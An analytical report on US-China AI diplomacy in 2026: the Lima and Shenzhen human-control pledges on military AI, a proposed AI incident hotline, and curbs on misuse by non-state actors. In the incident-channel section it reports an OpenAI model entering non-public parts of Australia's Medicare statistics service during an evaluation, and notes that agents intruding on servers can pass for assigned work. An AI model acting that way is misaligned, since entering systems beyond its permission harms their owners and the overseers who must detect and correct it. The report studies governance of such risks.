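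The presidents' conversation probably took the place of a formal round. Bessent and He, or their deputies, may have met on the sidelines without announcing it, but the two governments had good reason to publicise a successful AI session during a friendly summit. They did publicise the first meeting of the Board of Trade, a joint body for managing trade in selected goods, which officials held by video on November 13, though that meeting was much less sensitive. If there was no formal round, the AI Dialogue had held one known session by early December, in New York, before it was formally established.

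### Expectations for Miami

Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Most of the known unresolved issues concerned trade. The two governments had not yet completed a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Their truce was due to expire on January 10, 2027, although Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it.

The two governments had not yet set a date for a proper session of the AI dialogue or defined what counted as an incident for the incident channel. Anything larger was unlikely to come from the G20 itself, because the United States, as host, had asked the group not to govern AI. Progress would have to come from the two presidents' own meeting.

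### From diplomats to trade negotiators

Bessent and He Lifeng far outrank the officials who led the Geneva delegations in 2024. Bessent is a cabinet member who sees Trump often, and He Lifeng sits on the Communist Party's Politburo. They also prepare the summits. An idea either of them accepts can reach both presidents within days.

The incident channel shows the advantage of negotiating just before a summit. Bessent focused on it in New York, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), and the two governments announced it less than a week later. The Geneva officials had no summit ahead of them and had nothing to announce afterward. The subject explains some of the difference, since a phone line is much easier to accept than an American proposal about nuclear launch decisions. But a team with a summit four days away also has a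 deadline and a strong reason to find something both leaders can approve.

The trade channel has been less impressive between summits. More than four months passed between the Beijing agreement and the New York session, compared with six months between Woodside and Geneva, and the November round seems to have slipped. Senior negotiators are busy and, left to themselves, will give their time to whatever the next summit requires. George Chen of the Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that both sides may prefer to show results by beginning with something "relatively easy", meaning farm goods rather than AI and chip controls.

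The trade channel also lacks technical expertise. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) concludes from the Geneva talks that each delegation should pair senior officials with technical experts. The trade channel has the senior officials, but Bessent, Greer and He are all economic negotiators, and CAISI's model testers work for the Commerce Department, not for Bessent's Treasury. The Treasury's knowledge of banks would help with a cyberattack on the financial system. It would help much less with the exchange of testing methods that Bessent wants, for instance on whether a model can assist in making a weapon or evade its operators' control. The two governments could fix this quickly, because specialists can join a delegation at any time.

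MacCarthy and Schonander also wanted the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practice that involved no negotiation and excluded export controls and access to American models. That is difficult in a trade negotiation, where officials are used to exchanging concessions on one subject for concessions on another. The earlier channel was hardly insulated from other disputes, since the foreign ministry team in Geneva also raised chips. But the officials on the other side can now bargain with tariffs, purchases and investment, and AI safety could become part of the package.

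The arrangement has survived one shock so far. Trump and Xi still discussed AI in Shenzhen three days after the chip restrictions of November 16. This is weak evidence of resilience, because both men had many other reasons to meet and Xi was the host. The arrangement also depends heavily on their personal rapport. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", two weeks after the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cited analysts who saw the chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and the changed politics in Washington as tests of the thaw. If the truce collapses in January, the people responsible for the AI Dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs.

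## Human control over nuclear and other military decisions

Xi discussed human control of AI with both Biden and Trump, and each time an American official announced an agreement on its military use. The Lima statement of November 2024 concerns the use of nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 would cover a much wider range of military activity, but only Bessent has described it publicly.

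### The Lima sentence

Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House readout, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary also included the point about nuclear weapons.

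The nuclear sentence affirms the need for human control but promises no action, and it doesn't mention AI, though it comes in a paragraph about AI. The word "maintain" implies that people already have control, so neither government had to change anything. Sullivan acknowledged this. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported his explanation that nobody feared an imminent handover of the weapons to AI. He called the principle of human control "a good place to start".

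Sullivan also said in the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before. MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that this was a first for China, but that the United States, Britain and France had made similar declarations in 2022.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain promised in its defence AI strategy that year to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times. The United States, Britain and France also submitted a joint paper, with the same wording about "informing and executing" decisions, to the 2022 conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State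 Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar commitment.

The Lima statement on human control leaves out both "informing" and "executing" decisions. The omission of "informing" matters more, because most of the military uses of AI under discussion are meant to inform commanders.

By Chhabra's account, China was still rejecting the American position at talks in Geneva in May 2024. In July, China suspended separate arms control consultations to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. In September, it declined to endorse the final document of a summit on military AI in Seoul, which included the broader wording about informing and executing. Two months later, Xi accepted the shorter sentence. This sequence suggests that the Americans secured agreement by accepting narrower wording, but neither government has published drafts that would confirm it.

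The sentence about military AI in general seems to have come from China. In a position paper submitted to the UN in December 2021, China had urged countries to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". Each government seems to have got one sentence that used its own earlier language.

### From a warning to a launch

A decision to use nuclear weapons comes near the end of a sequence that involves many people and machines. The table shows the American procedure for responding to an attack, which is the best documented.

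| Step | What happens | Does the Lima sentence cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Planners match weapons to targets, mostly long in advance | No |
| Detection | Satellites pick up the heat of missile launches, and radars later track the missiles | No |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading | No |
| Options | Commanders brief the president on possible responses, drawn from the prepared plans | No |
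| Decision to use | The president orders a launch, or decides to wait or do nothing | Yes |
| Execution | Staff authenticate and send the order, and crews fire the weapons | Not by its wording |

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and China, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. Detecting and assessing the attack and sending the launch order use up some of that time. A president who wanted to launch before the missiles landed might have ten minutes or less to decide.

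China has traditionally planned to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating, which gives its leaders more time to decide. It promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept most warheads apart from their missiles. According to the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military, China is now building early-warning satellites and radars so that it can fire before incoming missiles arrive. If that is right, Chinese leaders will have as little time to decide as American presidents, and automated help with detection and assessment will become more attractive to them. This might explain why China resisted the word "informing", though the Chinese government hasn't said so.

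American commanders also want AI to help with nuclear decisions. A few weeks before the Lima meeting, General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command responsible for US nuclear forces, said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions itself. His position is compatible with the Lima sentence, which would allow software to detect a launch, judge it to be an attack and draw up the response, as long as a person then made the choice.

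The sentence also does not cover a launch caused by a malfunction or a hacker, because such a launch involves no decision to use a weapon. US law partly covers this gap. In the defence authorisation act that Biden signed in December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for deliberate human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

### Ten minutes and one recommendation

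Suppose an AI system combines satellite, radar and intelligence data and calculates with 97% confidence that 40 missiles are approaching. It displays a warning that the leader has ten minutes left and recommends one response. The leader consults aides, but they have seen only the same screen and can offer no reason to doubt it. The leader approves the launch.

This leader has complied with the literal wording of the Lima statement, because a person had the authority to refuse and chose not to.

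The answer is different under the 2022 wording because software both assessed the attack and chose which options to present, and both steps are critical to informing the decision. The leader's government would have to show that officers had examined the data themselves and could have overruled the system's conclusion, not just that aides had read its output aloud.

It is harder to say whether the leader had "control" in the ordinary sense. Nuclear decisions had similar limits before AI. The ten minutes come from the flight time of the missiles, and presidents have long depended on warning systems they do not understand and on menus of options that planners wrote. But the older arrangement had more people who could notice a mistake. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system, and the screens showed a large Soviet attack. Officers contacted the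 satellite and radar sites directly, learned that the sensors had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. In the example, the system had already merged every source, so the aides would have had nothing separate to check.

The confidence figure would not help the leader much either. Suppose a real attack comes on one day in a million, and the system detects practically every attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. Over a million days it would give about ten false alarms and one true one, so about ten in eleven of its alarms would be wrong, even though it would be right on 99.999% of days. An attack is more likely during a severe crisis, so an alarm then is more likely to be real. But somebody has to estimate how much more likely, and if the software's 97% already includes that estimate, the most important judgement in the sequence comes before the leader sees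 anything.

Small changes to the design would give the leader more meaningful control. For instance, the system could display the satellite and radar evidence separately and include waiting among the options. A second team could assess the raw data without seeing the system's conclusion. The Lima sentence requires none of these changes, but a system that launched automatically unless the leader vetoed it in time would clearly violate it. A leader who switched on an automatic retaliation system days before an attack would be a borderline case, because a person would have made the decision, but without knowing the circumstances in which the weapons would be used.

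### The Shenzhen understanding

The understanding that Bessent described on November 20, 2026 would extend well beyond nuclear weapons, though little is known about it apart from his remarks. According to AsiaOne, he first said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he put it a third way, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

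The first promise applies to every military decision in which AI has a part, even a ship's gun firing at an incoming missile, while the last applies only to the start of a major operation. A government could keep the last promise by having one person approve the start and then letting software run the rest of the campaign.

The Chinese record doesn't help to choose between them, because Xinhua's English readout contains only Xi's general call for human control. That call doesn't indicate a new commitment, since The Business Times had reported much the same words from him in September.

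The longer Chinese-language readout gives more of Trump's side of the conversation but still does not mention military operations. It reports that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", translating that last term literally. The four Chinese officials it names as present were all civilians.

No joint text of the understanding has appeared. AsiaOne's report relies on Bessent's interview and does not cite *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on the trip issued the same day. Bessent also mentioned other safeguards, according to the report, which does not identify them. He is the lead American negotiator on AI and could well have heard the presidents agree, but as Treasury secretary he has no authority over the armed forces, which would have to carry out the promise.

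Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin published a joint declaration on nuclear war on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) shows that it repeats an old formula, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but does not mention AI. The three leaders could naturally have restated the Lima sentence there, but Russia would have had to agree, so the omission proves little about what Trump and Xi said to each other. The declaration is also weak. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the dialogue had no timetable and that Putin said the text would not force countries to comply.

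Most likely, Trump and Xi exchanged general remarks about human control, and Bessent made them sound more definite. Xi may instead have agreed to the military point, and Chinese officials may have left it out because the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had not approved any wording. In either case, China has not publicly accepted the promise Bessent described.

### "Major" and "involved"

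Bessent did not define a "major" operation. An invasion would count, but a cyberattack that shut down a port might not, nor might a strike on one ship, even if the strike started a war. Automation is most tempting for small actions, because interceptors and drones often have to react faster than a person can. Small actions could also plausibly start a war between the two countries, for example if their automated patrol vessels fired on each other near Taiwan. A rule limited to major operations would not address that danger.

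The Shenzhen wording, "involved", is weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima sentence. "Involved" covers a commander who approves each strike after checking the evidence, which military lawyers often call having a human "in the loop". It also covers an operator who watches a screen and could press a stop button, often called a human "on the loop", though the button is of little use if the operator has only two seconds to press it. It could even cover the engineer who set the software's rules the year before.

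### Two definitions of "autonomous"

Agreement on this word would be the most misleading of all, because the two governments already define it differently.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised by the Biden administration in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new types before development and again before use. The appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. For example, a defensive system facing a wave of missiles may need to fire without an operator approving each shot.

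China has proposed an actual prohibition at the UN, but on a much narrower class of weapon. In papers of 2018 and 2022 for the talks on autonomous weapons, it listed five features:

- The weapon is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention or control through the whole of its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It can learn from its surroundings and expand its own abilities beyond what people expect.

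Most analysts read China's list as cumulative, meaning that China would call a weapon unacceptable only if it had every feature listed. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, because they could not recall it. In the 2022 paper, China also recognised a category of acceptable autonomous weapons that remain under human control. The ban China supported in 2018 covered only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development.

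A drone that searches an area for radar stations and attacks any it finds, but that an operator can call back, is autonomous under the American definition. Under the Chinese definition, it falls outside the unacceptable class because someone can stop it. If each government applied its own definition to Bessent's promise, the United States could not use such drones in major military actions unless a person approved their targets, while China could use them freely.

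The Pentagon is unlikely to have understood the promise that way, because its Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems to offset China's advantage in numbers. More probably, the two sides have not compared definitions. The September agreement on a memorandum about crisis communication between the two militaries, reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), at least gives officers an occasion to compare them.

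### Who has signed what

Governments have also tried to write broader rules. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, and the United States promoted its own declaration in parallel. The resulting documents are all political commitments without an inspection procedure.

| Document | Main content | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
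| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | General support for responsible military use of AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US political declaration, final version November 2023 | Testing, training, senior oversight and the ability to switch systems off | Author | Did not endorse |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | More detailed principles, including human involvement in informing and executing nuclear decisions | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
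| Lima statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| A Coruña document, February 2026 | Further practical steps for states | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations | Agreed, according to Bessent | No public confirmation |

The American declaration has more than 50 endorsements. It calls on governments to give senior officials oversight of high-consequence uses, train personnel not to trust a system's output too readily, and adopt safeguards that let people disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These provisions are more practical than anything in the Lima or Shenzhen statements. But the United States cut a clause on nuclear weapons from the final version to attract signatures.

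China endorsed the most general text and refused the more specific ones. A simple explanation is that it avoids rules that would bind the PLA. It also prefers to have such rules made at the UN and objects when groups of states write them elsewhere, and the American declaration was a rival's draft. Both motives probably contributed.

The American position changed more abruptly. The Biden administration signed every document in the series that it was offered. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and the United States and China were among those that declined. Nine months later, Bessent described a pledge to Xi that in some ways went further than the texts his government had declined to sign or stopped promoting. The Trump administration may prefer a promise between two leaders to a document negotiated by dozens of governments. Even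 so, its refusal in February makes it less likely that the Pentagon had prepared a detailed policy for Shenzhen.

Trump's remarks are also in tension with Bessent's. Bessent insisted that the pledge had "nothing to do with competition", but Trump had told Fox News in May that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing", according to a Geopolitechs transcript.

### Human approval in the Iran war

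The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 showed that human involvement in military decisions can mean little in practice. The US military used Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and rank targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

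That is one target about every 86 seconds. The figure overstates how rushed the work is, because many teams work in parallel and planners can prepare target lists before a war. Still, officers working at that pace must accept much of the system's output without checking it.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press accounts citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

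If the press accounts are right, a person could have approved the strike and still have failed to catch an error in the data. Every version of Bessent's pledge would permit this, because people were involved in the decision and a president had ordered the operation. The pledge also wouldn't help if the accounts are wrong and the mistake was entirely human. The case is relevant to nuclear weapons as well, because officers in a targeting cell usually have more time to question a recommendation than a president would have during a missile attack.

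### Why nobody can check

Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer made a judgement or merely confirmed a computer's. The same computers can run with or without a human approval step, and a software update can quickly remove it. To inspect the system properly, foreign experts would need access to the warning and command networks, which are among the most closely guarded assets of either country. What they learned could help their own government disable those networks in a war.

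Even with that access, inspectors would not know whether a leader in a real crisis would have the time and independent information to refuse to sign. They could confirm that the procedure requires a signature, and logs could show that someone had given it in every exercise.

A serious objection is that a government secretly planning to automate its launch decisions would agree to the Lima sentence as readily as one that was not, since agreeing requires no sacrifice and nobody could expose the lie. The other side therefore learns nothing from the agreement. It might even do harm if planners became less cautious because of it, or if leaders took credit for solving a problem they had barely started to discuss.

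A public statement by both leaders that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons can be useful without inspectors, because each side has its own reasons to comply. A missile ceiling is different, because a government that secretly breaches it gains more missiles. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine gives up personal control over the most important decision in the state and risks letting a software fault destroy the country. Neither Xi nor any American president has an obvious reason to want that. The main temptation to automate is fear that the other side has already done so and could strike faster than people can respond. A public statement by both leaders reduces that fear a little.

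China's conduct before Lima is also modest evidence that the sentence meant something to Chinese officials, contrary to the claim that signing had no downside for them. If it had none, they could have accepted the sentence in Geneva and gained some goodwill, but they held out for months longer. However, they may simply have disliked an American draft or been saving the concession for a summit.

The statement can also have effects inside each government. An officer who opposes an automated launch system can now cite the president's words against it, and a contractor proposing one has to explain how it is consistent with them. Officials from the two countries can use the statement to ask each other practical questions, such as who checks a warning before it reaches the leader. These effects are hard to measure, and they are strongest for the one step the statement covers. The statement offers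 much less protection in the ten-minute warning case, where the leader still makes the formal decision but software has shaped everything before it.

All of this applies less strongly to the Shenzhen understanding. The incentive to comply is smaller, because letting drones choose targets may win a commander a battle and does not put the country's survival at stake each time. A PLA officer also cannot quote the understanding to a superior, since no Chinese official has published it.

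## The channel for warning each other of AI incidents

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the talks so far, because it would give officials something specific to do when an AI system goes wrong. Each government promised the channel in one sentence of its September text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sentences, and neither defines an incident.

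### What Bessent has added

Most of the other public details come from Bessent. When he proposed the idea to He Lifeng in New York on September 20, he described a "notification mechanism" for a situation "that rises up to a national security level from AI" (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China*, 2026). He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The proposal left out chip export controls, and China had not yet said whether it accepted (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

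The two governments seem to have agreed to set up a channel before anyone had designed it. A week after they announced it, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that Bessent still "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. Bessent may have given that interview earlier, but in his speech of November 10 he again described a channel that the two sides had agreed to set up, not one that was working.

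In that speech Bessent said the line would be direct. Either government could use it to quickly notify the other of a serious incident "involving its SI models", as EconoTimes put it. If "its" is meant literally, each government would report only on models from its own country. The arrangement would then not cover a Chinese warning about an American model loose in a Chinese network.

EconoTimes noted in mid-November that public documents still did not specify who would staff the channel, what they would have to report, or what the receiving government should do. The documents also set no deadline.

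After the Beijing summit, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published a design that fills some of these gaps. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary line between civilian agencies. The State Department could run the American side with technical help from CAISI, which already works with the leading developers. The foreign ministry could run the Chinese side with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator. The paper defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". Messages would contain technical facts and would not assign blame. Neither government has adopted the design. It gives no role to the Treasury, which negotiated the channel.

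### How a warning would travel

A company first has to notice an incident. Developers run large numbers of agents in training and testing, and an agent that enters someone else's server can look much like one doing its assigned work. Staff may discover the intrusion only weeks later, when they review the logs. With an open-weight model, there may be no company able to notice, because people run it on their own machines, where the developer never sees what it does. Bessent told Brown that China had not realised how powerful its open-weight models were.

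The company then has to tell its government. Bessent said the US government's reviews of new models are voluntary. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report the most serious safety incidents, but the reports go to a state office and are usually due within 15 days. A company also has reasons to wait, including the risk of lawsuits, bad publicity and uncertainty about what happened. Elmgren and Koh consider incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries and warn that this could cause misperception. For example, Chinese officials might ask about an intrusion, and Washington might truthfully reply that it knew nothing. If an American laboratory's agent later turned out to be responsible, Washington would appear to have lied.

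Once officials know about an incident, they have to decide whether it is serious enough to report. Bessent's test of a "national security level" leaves unclear whose security counts. A break-in at a Chinese ministry might pose no danger to the United States but still look like an attack to China.

Officials may also stay silent to avoid embarrassment. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to produce an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. To report this national security incident, Washington would have had to tell Beijing that American forces had nearly seized a Chinese ship because of a software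 error.

A warning can also expose technical weaknesses. An account of how an AI agent broke into a network may reveal a flaw that hackers could exploit elsewhere, or that an intelligence agency would like to keep secret for its own use.

The next problem is speed. American and Chinese experts warned in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked. A message would arrive too late if diplomats, military officers, intelligence agencies and a company's lawyers all had to approve it. Somebody on duty would need the authority to send a short first warning and fill in the details afterwards.

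The receiving side has to check that the message really came from the other government. Dedicated equipment and codes agreed in advance can confirm this, which matters more now that AI can imitate an official's voice. But they can't confirm that the message is true. A government whose spies had been caught could falsely claim that an experimental AI agent had escaped.

The sender could make its warning easier to check by giving the times of the intrusion, the network addresses involved and the agent's actions, which the receiver could compare with its own logs. A match would show that the sender knew about the intrusion, but not that it was an accident. The timing of the warning is better evidence of intent. A spy has little reason to reveal an operation that nobody has noticed, so a warning is much more believable if it arrives before the victim finds the intrusion.

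Finally, the receiver has to respond. It might acknowledge the message, ask for more information and delay any retaliation while its engineers investigate. Neither government has publicly promised to do any of this. A civilian who receives the warning would also need to reach the armed forces before they reacted on their own.

### If the Medicare portal had been Chinese

In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely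 unacceptable".

If the portal had belonged to China's health authorities and the channel had already existed, the published terms would still not have required the United States to report the breach. The September texts contain no duty to report any particular event. American officials could reasonably have decided that a minor breach of a statistics service did not reach a "national security level". It would probably not have met Elmgren and Koh's definition either, since it put no lives in danger and needed no large-scale response. American officials also could not have warned China until OpenAI told them about the breach.

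Chinese officials might have seen the event differently. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical networks to report serious security incidents within an hour, so the Chinese government could have known about the break-in long before the US government did. Its investigators would have found that an American company that also works for the Pentagon had entered a government system without permission, and three months of American silence would have looked like concealment.

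A simple rule would cover this case: each government would report any unauthorised entry by one of its developers' agents into the other's official systems within two days of learning about it, whatever the damage. Companies would have to report such entries to their own government even sooner. The main objection is that each report would be an admission that a company had broken into a foreign government's network, which could expose the company to prosecution or a lawsuit. Many of the reports would also be trivial, but this is partly an advantage because Elmgren and Koh want officials to keep the line working through regular exchanges outside emergencies. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also call for regular communication in *Before the first AI crisis*.

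### The record of earlier lines

The two countries have had crisis links since 1998. That January they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet to discuss the safety of ships and aircraft that encounter each other at sea. In April they announced a secure telephone link between their presidents, and in February 2008 they agreed on another between their defence ministries, according to War on the Rocks.

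The telephone links have often failed in crises. Elmgren and Koh write that American calls went unanswered after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the defence link require 48 hours' notice. China left the link dormant during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 but never formally suspended it.

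The balloon incident of February 2023 is the closest precedent for an AI accident. A Chinese balloon crossed the United States. China said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course, and the United States said it was spying. After an American fighter shot it down on February 4, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, even though it had called the flight an accident, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. A similar refusal after an AI incident would leave the other side to work out the cause alone.

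Scheduled contacts have done better. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress that he had spoken to his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to reassure him that the United States was not about to attack. He said China had requested the second call. The maritime meetings have also survived interruptions. China cancelled them after Pelosi's visit, and they resumed in April 2024. Godek and Elmgren conclude in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that such arrangements can survive if meetings are regular, their scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them.

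It remains unclear whether a better hotline would have changed the outcome of a crisis. *call me maybe*, an investigation of hotlines for the charity Founders Pledge, found little empirical evidence that they work.

In September 2026 the two militaries also promised a memorandum on crisis communication, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It is not yet clear how the memorandum would relate to the AI channel. In Lawfare, Christian Ruhl suggested in 2024 that one AI hotline could cover both civilian and military systems. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts, while Godek and Elmgren would adapt the existing defence links for military AI. Separate lines would probably be more durable. But in the first hours of an incident nobody may know whether a rogue agent is civilian or military, so the office running each line would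 need to pass messages to the other immediately.

### Why Beijing distrusts hotlines

Ruhl's 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was titled "Beijing is unavailable to take your call". China's reasons for not answering are partly strategic. American ships and aircraft regularly operate near China's coast, and China wants them to leave. Some Chinese officials and scholars have compared crisis lines to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver to go faster. By this argument, American commanders have more reason to stay away if a collision might escalate.

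Refusing a call is also an easy way to show anger, and it denies Washington the chance to present itself as the calmer party. China's chain of command is another obstacle. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and an officer who picks up the phone can say very little until senior leaders have agreed on a position. Some calls may go unanswered more because officers lack instructions than because anyone decided to snub the caller.

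These objections apply less strongly to AI. China has no equivalent demand that American laboratories leave its neighbourhood, and its own models could cause the next incident. Bessent told Brown that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this had helped convince China of AI's power. If both governments expect to need the line, neither has much reason to ask for something in return for using it. Elmgren and Koh regard this shared sense of danger as the best protection against Chinese demands for concessions. However, the civilian hosts they prefer would not solve the problem of authority, because a Chinese regulator would also hesitate to discuss a possible American attack without instructions from superiors.

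### LaRoche's argument about thresholds

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. But according to EconoTimes, he argues that the United States and China have not agreed which incidents call for a warning or how the recipient should respond. One government could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack even if the line between them works.

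No direct reply to LaRoche is known, but Elmgren and Koh had already argued for starting early. They accept that the two countries lack shared definitions and good domestic reporting, but say AI is advancing too quickly to wait for either. They think a voluntary channel would require little and could develop later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also thinks cooperation could start small, with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder it.

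LaRoche is right about the gap. In the Medicare example, officials in both capitals could have followed the published terms and still disagreed about whether a warning was due. But the gap need not delay the line, since officials could agree on a list of reportable events while they test the equipment. The danger is that they will install the line and never write the list. The maritime agreement is a discouraging example because the two militaries began meeting under it in 1998 but did not adopt detailed rules for encounters between their ships until 2014, and the fatal collision near Hainan happened in between.

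## Keeping dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists

The incident channel would help after an AI system had done harm. Both governments also say they want to prevent some of that harm by keeping dangerous AI away from people who would misuse it. Bessent said the aim of the May 2026 "protocol" was "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models", according to the transcript Geopolitechs published.

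Xi used broader terms, telling Trump in September that the two sides could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to China's Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The readout presents this as Xi's own proposal, though Wang Yi later described a joint agreement. Xi had also called for measures to "prevent abuses and malicious use" in a July speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), so the wording was probably standard for China and not a concession to Trump.

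According to the Chinese account, Trump replied that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on AI. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that hours earlier he had written online, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Prosecutors can punish a criminal who misuses a model, but they usually act after the attack.

### Why the interests overlap

Neither the United States nor China benefits when criminals use AI to rob the other's banks, and neither can solve the problem alone. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* points out that if Washington restricted access to its most dangerous models and Beijing didn't, terrorists could get equivalent ones from China. According to scholars at Fudan University, American moderates think this kind of cooperation depends on a practical need to control risk and does not require strategic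 trust.

The argument is stronger for biology than for hacking. Nobody can reliably confine a contagious pathogen to an enemy's territory, so both governments have reason to fear its release, no matter who is responsible. Cyberattacks can be aimed at a single country, and governments sometimes tolerate gangs that attack only foreigners, as Russia has long done with ransomware groups. A government may even benefit when such gangs damage a rival.

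### How Mythos changed the discussion

Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found vulnerabilities that human experts had missed for decades. Mythos could reportedly also chain exploits together, which can give an attacker control of a whole machine when a single flaw may only give access to an ordinary user's account.

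Anthropic let only its own researchers, selected partners and vetted security specialists use Mythos. Most of the flaws Mythos had found still had no patch, so anyone with a similar model could have found and exploited them before they were fixed. Geopolitechs reports that Singapore's cybersecurity agency asked the boards of all its critical infrastructure operators to reassess their defences.

On April 24, a US Treasury official said that Trump and Xi would discuss AI safety and threats from non-state actors. American officials later told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*). Sullivan said the Trump team had earlier lacked interest, but that this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

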